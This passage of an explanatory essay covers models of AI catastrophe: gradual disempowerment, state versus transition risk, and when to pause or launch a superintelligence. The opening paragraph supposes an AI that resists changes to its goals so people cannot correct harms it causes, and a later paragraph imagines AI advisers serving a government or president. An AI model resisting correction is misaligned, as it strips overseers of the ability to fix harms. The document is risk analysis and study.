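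Growiec and Prettner describe a related danger that could follow even a successful handover to AI. An AI whose goals match human interests at first might cause side effects that start out negligible and later become lethal, such as a pollutant or the psychological effects of living without meaningful choices. If the AI resists changes to its goals, people can't correct it when they discover the harm, which in the model's terms means r is zero.

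### Evidence from everyday use

The best evidence so far concerns individuals. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety tests miss harms that develop over many conversations. They give the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same view until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

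Their evidence from social media supports parts of this mechanism. Brady and colleagues found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. But effects differ greatly between people. Beyens and colleagues found that adolescents' social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

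Results for chatbots are also mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In a four-week randomized trial, Fang and colleagues found that neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation they assigned had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

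These studies are weak evidence for an accumulative catastrophe because they lasted weeks and measured individual feelings and habits, which are very different from the collapse of a society. Li and colleagues don't claim that repeated use is harmful in general, and they note that a later response can correct an earlier mistake or weaken a harmful pattern. To estimate whether damage builds up, researchers would need to measure both how much harm AI does and how quickly people recover.

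### Objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have often collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. An accumulative catastrophe requires repair to fail almost everywhere at once and never resume.

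Another objection is that the interactions are too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to monitor more closely, and she calls for simulations and a search for early warning signs. Her reply supports the research program more than the hypothesis, because she leaves open where the critical thresholds are. Even in ecology, where scientists have identified some tipping points, other scientists doubt that the concept is useful outside theory.

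*Why do we need social singularity?* observes that gradual accounts also tend to assume that AI keeps advancing while society weakens. But AI development needs chip factories, electricity and investors. A society in serious trouble might build and use less AI, which would reduce the damage AI adds each month. This effect would be weaker if AI already ran most of the economy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, guesses that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might manage difficult problems better and give people more effective control over their situation. Defenders of the disempowerment argument ask whom such AI would be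 aligned to. AI that served the state as an institution might leave officials approving decisions they had no real power over, and AI that served a president personally could lead to a dictatorship.

Another objection in the commentary is that people could deal with these problems as they emerged. Honest AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence, and voters or shareholders who still held formal control could then change course. Defenders answer that a warning doesn't guarantee a response. Climate scientists have agreed for decades about the dangers of warming, and governments still haven't done enough. An AI adviser loyal to the government might also refuse to help citizens make the political changes they needed.

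This last disagreement is largely about how quickly people repair the damage. If they correct most harms within a few months, safety and institutions can lag behind capability by some months without the damage becoming fatal. If corrections take decades, as they have with climate change, safety and institutions can lag by almost no time.

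## State risk and transition risk: whether slower progress is safer

Slowing AI progress gives people more time to prepare for stronger systems but also lengthens their exposure to the systems they already have. Whether slower progress is safer depends on how much of the danger comes from time spent at each capability level and how much from moving between levels.

### From *Superintelligence* to *The Precipice*

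Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* mentions a few earlier uses. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. People therefore have some reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. A step risk, or transition risk, gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because its size usually doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

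According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI. This was a large part of his reason for not celebrating faster computer hardware.

The philosopher Toby Ord took up the distinction in his book on threats to humanity's whole future, *The Precipice* (2020). He pictures humanity walking along a narrow ledge, in what he believes is the most dangerous period it will ever go through. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the precipice of the title isn't a cliff that people can back away from. The image fits both state risk and transition risk, because humanity is more likely to fall if it lingers on the ledge or if it runs.

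### When risk depends only on the level reached

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) modeled this trade-off mathematically. They considered technology in general and defined catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

They begin with pure state risk. Let A be the level of technology, Ȧ the speed at which it rises, and δ(A) the hazard rate at level A. Crossing a short stretch of technology dA takes a time of dA/Ȧ, and the hazard rate during that time is δ(A). Adding up all the stretches gives the cumulative hazard:

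H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Because speed is in the denominator, going faster always lowers H, the hazard that people accumulate over a given range of technology. Doubling the speed halves the time they spend at each level, which halves H.

The benefit of faster progress may take a while to appear. In a hypothetical example, AI passes through three levels with hazard rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 a month, then reaches a level that is perfectly safe. The table compares developers who spend six months at each dangerous level with developers who spend three.

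| Chance of catastrophe by | Six months per level | Three months per level |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6% | 11% |
| Month 9 | 14% | 14% |
| Month 18 | 26% | 14% |

For the first nine months, the faster path is more dangerous because it reaches the middle level sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people living through such a period could wrongly conclude that faster progress had lowered their chance of long-term survival. Someone who cared only about the next six months would be right to prefer the slower path.

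All this assumes that a safe level exists. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of speed can only change when it happens. Stopping at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year gives an average wait of 1,000 years before catastrophe, while advancing quickly to a level where the rate stays at 1 percent gives only about 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases. Someone who believes that no safe level exists therefore has a good reason to stop early.

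### Why stopping forever is fatal

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually, and permanent stagnation leaves people with such a hazard. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 690 years and 90 percent after about 2,300.

Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

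Progress can also be too slow even if it never stops. If the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, whereas it stays finite if the rate falls in proportion to 1/t². Very slow growth may therefore make eventual catastrophe as certain as stagnation would.

The argument about stagnation concerns stopping forever, so it doesn't support a general case against slowing down. A one-year pause at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. Some readers have still taken the argument as a case against any slowdown. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, concludes that slowing technology usually raises the total risk once danger exists.

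A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* raised another doubt. If risk is low now but would rise to a very high peak with further progress, it might be better to stay at the current level. If getting past the peak carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, people could live with a risk of 0.1 percent a year for 223 years before the cumulative risk was as high. Those who care mostly about the next few generations might reasonably prefer to stay. Those who give great weight to the distant future would want humanity to get past the peak eventually, since that offers an 80 percent chance of lasting safety, compared with none if the annual risk stays at 0.1 percent forever.

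### When the danger lies in the advance

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed. In slides from January 2025 they write it as Ȧ^ζ f(A), where f(A) allows some discoveries to be more dangerous than others and the exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Multiplying by the time spent on each stretch, dA/Ȧ, gives

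H = ∫ f(A) Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1 this factor is 1, so speed makes no difference, because developers face twice the hazard rate for half the time. At ζ = 2 the cumulative hazard doubles, and at ζ = 0.5 it falls to 0.71 times its original value.

In the neutral case, ζ = 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of when it is run. The economist Charles Jones has used this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model of technology, and a fixed edge at an unknown capability level also gives ζ = 1. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when run together than one after another. This could happen in AI if developers who train models in quick succession have less time to study each one, or if the same safety staff have to divide their attention among more projects. ζ would be below 1 if running experiments together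 made each one less dangerous. Nobody has measured ζ for AI.

If the only danger is transition risk (ζ = 1), stopping forever is the safest choice, because the developer never reaches the later levels and so avoids their risk. A developer who slows down, or who pauses and then continues, still reaches them. A temporary pause therefore reduces risk only if people use it to make the next advance safer.

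### The safest speed

When both kinds of risk are present, going too fast and going too slowly are both dangerous. Take one stretch of progress, with its length set to 1, and let developers cross it at a constant speed v. The crossing lasts 1/v months. State risk adds a hazard of a per month, or a/v in total. Transition risk with ζ = 2 adds bv² per month, which comes to bv over the crossing. The cumulative hazard is

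H = a/v + bv

Its slope is −a/v² + b, and setting this to zero gives the safest speed:

v = √(a/b)

At that speed the two kinds of risk are equal, and H is 2√(ab). The next table uses the invented values a = 0.01 and b = 0.36.

| Months to cross | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from advancing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 11% |
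| 12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 14% |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 23% |

Six months is the safest time in this example. Developers who would otherwise take one month should slow down, and developers who would take two years should speed up. Missing the safest speed by a factor of two in either direction raises the risk by less than three percentage points, so even a rough estimate of it would be useful.

Safety measures lower the risk and also change the safest speed. If better security cut a to a quarter of its value, H at the best speed would halve and the best crossing time would rise from six months to twelve. Making each new training run less dangerous, by cutting b to a quarter, would also halve H, but the best crossing time would fall to three months. The safest wait before building the next model is therefore longer for developers who can contain their present models well.

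The pattern doesn't depend on the square used in the example. According to passages that 2PM reproduces from the December 2025 version of the paper, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest speed may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in that version that the safest speed is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that speed, after which they have to trade wealth against safety.

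We can't tell from this result whether AI development is slower or faster than the safest speed, because that depends on the values of a and b for AI, which nobody knows. At ζ = 1, H would be a/v + b, so faster would always be safer, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

### When safety follows the calendar

The state-risk result also assumes that people speed up everything that affects risk by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this assumption and note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. The assumption fits AI poorly if capability is outpacing safety, because faster capability research then brings dangerous systems forward more than it does safeguards.

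They give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² because policies and tools improve over time, regardless of technology. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite. If k is above 1, the total is infinite, because technology grows too fast for the improvements in policies and tools to limit it.

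If t is measured in years and the hazard rate is scaled to start at 0.1 a year, then with k = 0.5 the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.2, and the chance that catastrophe ever happens is 18 percent. With k = 1.5, the chance is 83 percent after 99 years and approaches 100 percent over time. The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, so a falling hazard rate doesn't prove that people are moving at a safe speed.

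Laws and institutions are the most obvious safeguards that depend on the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a study of how regulators could control the scale of a new technology, notes that people need time to put economic policies and legal rules in place and to develop technical protections such as AI safety research. It adds that a technology's harms may be harder to mitigate at large scale, which is another reason to expand its use slowly.

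Safety research could follow either the calendar or capability. Human researchers working at a steady pace will have learned twice as much after two years as after one, however strong the latest models are. If AI does most of the research, the results may come with each gain in capability. The difference matters even when speed is otherwise neutral. Imagine a stretch of progress that would add a transition hazard of 0.2 at today's level of safety, with ζ = 1:

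- If safety research halves the danger of further steps every year, crossing in one year carries a 13 percent chance of catastrophe and crossing in two years carries 10 percent.
- If it halves the danger each time developers cover half the stretch, the chance is 10 percent at either speed.

In the first case, the extra year lowers the transition hazard by 0.036, so the slower crossing is better only if the state hazard is below 0.003 a month. In the second case, any state risk makes the faster crossing better.

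Much of the disagreement about slowing AI therefore comes from disagreement about what drives safety. People who doubt that AI can do reliable safety research, or who think slow legislation is the main obstacle, should expect safety to depend more on how much time passes. Those who expect AI to advance safety as quickly as capability have less reason to want a slowdown.

### Whether the time of perils ends

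Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safe one follows. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", and Ord and the philosopher Derek Parfit have defended versions of it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of the idea have mostly asserted it without a strong defense.

How much good a reduction in risk can do depends on whether the danger is temporary. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 20 percent a century forever, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one more. If the danger ended after this century, the same effort could save a very long future.

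The mathematics of state risk alone gives no reason to think that the danger will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, speeding it up in the belief that this trend will reverse would rest on "blind hope". They do expect a reversal, because as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. On this account, risk rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after a similar one that some of them find in pollution.

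This argument began with a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Thorstad considers it the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objects that consumption creates the risk in the draft's model, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology, so consuming less might do little to reduce them. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research had sharply diminishing returns.

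Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands the objection. It makes the hazard rate proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is now the share of possible consumption that people keep. Better technology raises the hazard directly, and people can lower it by reducing x, for instance by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. Under the best policy, long-term survival is possible if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is above 1. Economists often estimate γ to be between 1 and 2.

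In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving permanently. A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, even though everything in the model favors acceleration.

The reply answers Thorstad's complaint about consumption, but the new model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that people who put all the gains from new technology into safety can lower the hazard rate without becoming poorer. If some technology creates danger faster than its proceeds can pay for safety, the argument fails. Much of the disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe is about whether AI is such a technology.

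AI may also move too fast for growing wealth to help. In the simulation, people become more cautious over decades, but the takeoff period in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow by only 3 percent in that time. AI could make people rich much faster, but governments and companies would still have to turn the money into working safeguards within months.

Good policy could reduce transition risk too. A higher hazard rate gives people a reason to spend more on safety, so a short acceleration may lower total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, the break-even value of ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1). They warn that the formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. That is reasonable for monitoring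 wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Similarly, each AI developer has to secure its own models, though it can share what it learns about securing them.

Rivalry is the most serious problem for the economic argument. One commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* notes that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration may fail to reduce risk, or may increase it, if policy is far from optimal, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that policy is far from optimal. AI developers and governments that fear losing a race fit this description. Greater wealth would let them pay for more safety, but they would still have a reason to hurry.

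In the authors' model, faster growth makes the world safer partly because it leads people to regulate risky technology strictly sooner. The authors don't present their result as a case against regulation.

### A passage that ends, or a lasting condition

People who see AI as a transition risk expect the world to go through a limited number of risky steps and then become much safer than it is now. Once someone has built a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, it could help prevent others from building unsafe ones and reduce older dangers such as nuclear war.

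Nuclear weapons show how a transition can leave a state risk behind. The United States took about three years to build the first ones, and the danger of nuclear war has lasted more than eighty years. AI could be similar if many countries and companies run powerful systems indefinitely, if thieves can copy the models, or if attackers keep finding ways around the safeguards. One safe, successful system wouldn't end the danger unless it changed these conditions.

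Whether a risk counts as a state risk or a transition risk depends partly on the period considered. Ten years of running imperfect systems would be a state risk for everyone who lived through them. Over a longer period, they would look like part of a transition if a safe and stable arrangement followed. Gan avoids choosing between the two by assigning both kinds of hazard to AI.

If AI is a transition that ends, the value of a pause depends on what people do during it. Suppose the transition has a cumulative hazard of 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, and today's systems add 0.001 a month. A year's pause would add 0.012, so to lower the total risk, the work done in that year would only have to cut the transition's hazard by more than 2.4 percent. If developers paused later, when the systems in use added 0.01 a month, the pause would add 0.12, and the year's work would have to remove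 more than 24 percent of a remaining hazard of 0.5.

If AI creates a lasting risk, delay by itself achieves less. A permanent risk of 0.5 percent a year gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. Delaying its onset by ten years lowers that chance to 36 percent, while halving the annual risk without any delay lowers it to 22 percent. A delay would be much more valuable if governments used it to agree on limits before the technology spread, because agreement might be harder once many countries had powerful systems.

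The risk during a pause also depends on what developers pause. If they stop training stronger models but keep the current ones in service, they remove the transition hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues. With a state hazard of 0.01 a month, a year-long pause carries an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers also replaced their strongest model with an older one whose hazard was 0.002 a month, the chance would be 2.4 percent.

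## When further waiting stops paying

Suppose most of the danger from AI comes on one date, when somebody launches a superintelligence. Waiting lets researchers make that launch safer, but it also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. Eventually, another year of waiting adds more risk from these other dangers than it removes from the launch.

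### The rule for one risky launch

Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds on the same trade-off. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all danger for good, that a failed one means extinction, and that people only want to maximize the chance of the good outcome. Let p be the probability that a launch at time t fails and m the yearly hazard from everything else. To reach the good outcome, people have to survive the wait and then launch successfully, which has probability

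(1 − p) e^(−mt)

If safety research lowers p at a proportional rate s, another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about sp. But there is also a chance m that catastrophe strikes during that year, which would waste a launch that had a 1 − p chance of succeeding. Waiting pays as long as sp is greater than m(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = m / (m + s)

In Binder's example, launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, which puts the threshold at about 1 percent. A launch risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 39 years to fall that far. With a background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the threshold is 20 percent and the wait is about nine years.

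| Years of waiting | Chance of the good outcome, m = 0.1% | Chance of the good outcome, m = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 61% |
| 9 | 79% | 64% |
| 20 | 91% | 57% |
| 39 | 95% | 37% |
| 80 | 92% | 14% |

People following this rule launch while the system is still unsafe by any strict standard, because they weigh the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. If safety research made no progress, s would be zero and the threshold would be 100 percent, so any gamble would be better than waiting for some other catastrophe.

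The rule also sets a different launch threshold depending on whose interests are counted. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk from launching fell to 9 percent, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1 percent. Binder therefore worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government. In the simple model, though, the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9 percent. Publishing the technique does harm only if the extra time before launch would have led to something better, such as an agreement to wait.

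### Counting the deaths of people alive now

Bostrom uses a much higher background hazard because he counts ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In this paper he considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves what is best for humanity's long-term survival to future work.

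In his basic model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, which he represents as a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

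Being able to wait changes the answer. Write m₀ for the death rate before the launch and m₁ for the rate after it. The launch that maximizes average life expectancy comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

This is nearly the same as Binder's threshold. The table gives the best waiting times for a range of starting risks.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
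|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

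The figure of 31.4 years comes from Bostrom's formula. His published table gives 14.3 instead, apparently by mistake, as a commenter on the paper's online version also found.

An early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research lowers it by 1 percent a year, waiting a year reduces the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an even chance of saving them, so the delay loses 1.25 points. If research lowers the risk by 99 percent a year, it falls to 0.5 percent after one year, and waiting longer gains almost nothing. The longest waits make sense at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to justify a delay but takes years to remove most of the risk.

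The best time to launch depends heavily on whether one counts years of life for people alive today or humanity's chance of survival. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year, launching immediately gives people alive today an average of 700 more years, and launching after 9.4 years gives them 910. Waiting about 38 years, as Binder's rule would recommend with only a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, gives them 565, because most of them would die first. But the longer wait gives humanity a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction and reaching the good outcome, compared with 81 percent for launching after 9.4 years.

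The best wait also depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, for example because it could not stop aging, the best wait in the same case would be 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

Bostrom tries other ways of valuing the years gained. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also care less about each extra year the longer they live, it rises to 8.4 years. These changes matter more when safety progress is slow. At 1 percent progress a year, discounting alone changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

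### Quickly to AGI, then a pause

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before anyone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined), researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will be like. Once they have it, they can study it, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress just after AGI becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns.

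In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research lowers the launch risk by 5 percent a year until then. After that, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year from then on. If launching today carries a 50 percent risk, the risk is 39 percent when AGI arrives, 27 percent after the first four months and 20 percent a year later. Another year would lower it by only one percentage point, while about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. The best pause after AGI arrives is therefore 1.3 years. It would be about nine months if the risk today were 20 percent, and five years if it were 95 percent.

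When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan if the risk today is 50 percent is to skip the first five years and still pause for 1.3 years. This raises the launch risk from 20 to 26 percent but avoids five years of deaths. If the risk today were 80 percent, the best plan would be to use all five years and then pause for 2.2 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

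The burst of progress also complicates Binder's rule, which takes only the next moment into account and so can lead people to launch during a slow period even when a much faster one is coming. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent, other dangers add 2.5 percent a year, and a year of research would lower the launch risk only to about 19 percent. Under the rule, people should launch now, with an 80 percent chance of success. But if they knew that the four-month burst would follow that slow year, they could raise the chance to 84 percent by waiting until the burst ended.

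Developers could use test results to decide how long to pause. Bostrom models a developer who initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The benefit depends on developers being willing to stop when a test goes badly.

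A late pause is also hard to arrange. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one where the leading developer uses up its lead, since this needs no new regulator. But he puts the current lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his model recommends. A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement. He warns that these could push development into secret or military programs, let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't use the models to recommend any particular policy.

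### Whose survival counts

Many critics reject the decision to leave out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while keeping a way to disown the conclusion, since Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore their other preferences. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

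Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points. Jan Kulveit wrote that the calculation leaves out living people's desire for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of a more plausible and complicated view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that the 97 percent figure was meant to show only that average life expectancy would be higher below that level of risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. On who decides, he pointed out that a patient makes the final choice about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defense of doing the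 calculation, but it doesn't answer the objection to using the result to guide policy.

Even a small concern for future people makes the wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from another 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk fell from about 19 to 6 percent. Under the same assumption, every case in Bostrom's table had a wait of at least four years. The case for launching early is therefore weak for anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after their own death.

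Another group of commenters thought the choice between superintelligence and death from old age was a false one, because people might live much longer through ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from narrower AI, and some might have their brains preserved until doctors could revive them. If medicine halved the death rate, the best wait would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years in the case with a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress. Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify a longer wait, and in one of his models he assumes a very large fall in deaths as soon as AGI becomes possible. But he considers progress on aging slow so far and doubts that many people would choose preservation. He gives no probability for a medical breakthrough and assumes none in his main tables.

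### Guessed rates and a single date

All these results depend on how quickly safety research lowers the launch risk, which nobody has measured. The shape of the decline is also a guess. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also starts from a 50 percent risk but assumes that each year of research removes about one percentage point, so that solving the problem would take 50 years. Under that assumption, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, people should wait the full 50 years instead of 39. With a hazard of 2.5 percent, they should launch immediately instead of after nine years.

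Bostrom advises readers not to take the specific numbers too seriously. The uncertainty is a reason for some waiting, because waiting needlessly does much less harm than launching too early. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent, other dangers add 2.5 percent a year, and people don't know whether research will lower the launch risk by 1 percent or by 50 percent a year. If progress is slow, waiting four years lowers the chance of the good outcome from 50 to 47 percent. If progress is fast, the same wait raises it from 50 to 88 percent.

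Another assumption in the models is that somebody chooses a single launch date. Bostrom concedes that developers may instead deploy stronger systems gradually, but he expects the same considerations to apply. He is partly right, since people can ask at each step whether another month of preparation would do more good than harm. But a gradual rollout also lets them learn from early failures and stop, and each step may remove only part of the background danger.

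In Charles Jones's 2024 model, which Bostrom discusses, AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people run it. How long they choose to run it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends this model to allow pauses for safety work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile for some parameter values. The trade-off therefore remains when the risk is spread over time, although there is no longer a single threshold for going ahead.

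### If AI is already dangerous during the wait

The analysis so far counts only dangers from outside AI during the wait. If people keep using powerful AI systems while they prepare for the launch, those systems add a state risk. This raises m in Binder's formula, so waiting stops reducing total risk sooner. The table assumes a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with other dangers at 0.1 percent a year.

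| Yearly hazard from AI already in use | Launch risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39 years |
| 1% | 10% | 16 years |
| 5% | 34% | 4 years |
| 12% (1% a month) | 55% | None |

In the last row, people should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction because the systems they already have are so dangerous. Bostrom finds the same effect on a smaller scale. In his scenario with AGI five years away, doubling the death rate from the moment AGI becomes possible shortens the best pause from 2.2 to 1.3 years if the launch risk today is 80 percent. If the launch risk today is 50 percent, the best pause stays at 1.3 years because the rapid early progress in safety is still worth waiting for.

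Waiting also gets harder to justify as the launch gets safer. If existing systems pose a hazard of 1 percent a month, another month of waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts the launch risk by more than 1 percent of its current value when that risk is 50 percent, and by more than 9 percent of its current value when it is 10 percent. Gan uses a version of this comparison to value each month of a pause, accounting for how much computing power goes into safety research during the pause.

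But a dangerous wait is a reason to launch early only if launching is the best way to end the danger. Developers could also restrict or withdraw the systems that cause it. If they cut existing AI's hazard from 12 to 1 percent a year, the best wait would rise from zero to 16 years, and the chance of the good outcome would rise from 50 to 75 percent. Withdrawing the systems might slow safety research, since researchers use them. Even if withdrawal halved the speed of progress, the chance of the good outcome would still be 65 percent, after a wait of about 20 years.

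People would also have less to gain by hurrying if other developers kept running unsafe systems after a successful launch.

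## How many months of lag are affordable: a calibrated scenario

Waiting is worth the risk only if safety research achieves enough in the meantime. Gan works through one scenario with a specific rate of safety progress, in which both running AI systems and improving them create danger. From this we can work out how many months safety can lag, provided the scenario's assumptions hold.

### The parts of the hazard

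In Gan's model, the hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S)

F is capability on Gan's scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is the amount it rises in a month. The monthly state risk at capability F is h(F). The transition risk k(F) is per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by Ḟ gives a monthly figure. S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk from then on, because e^(−0.69) is about one half.

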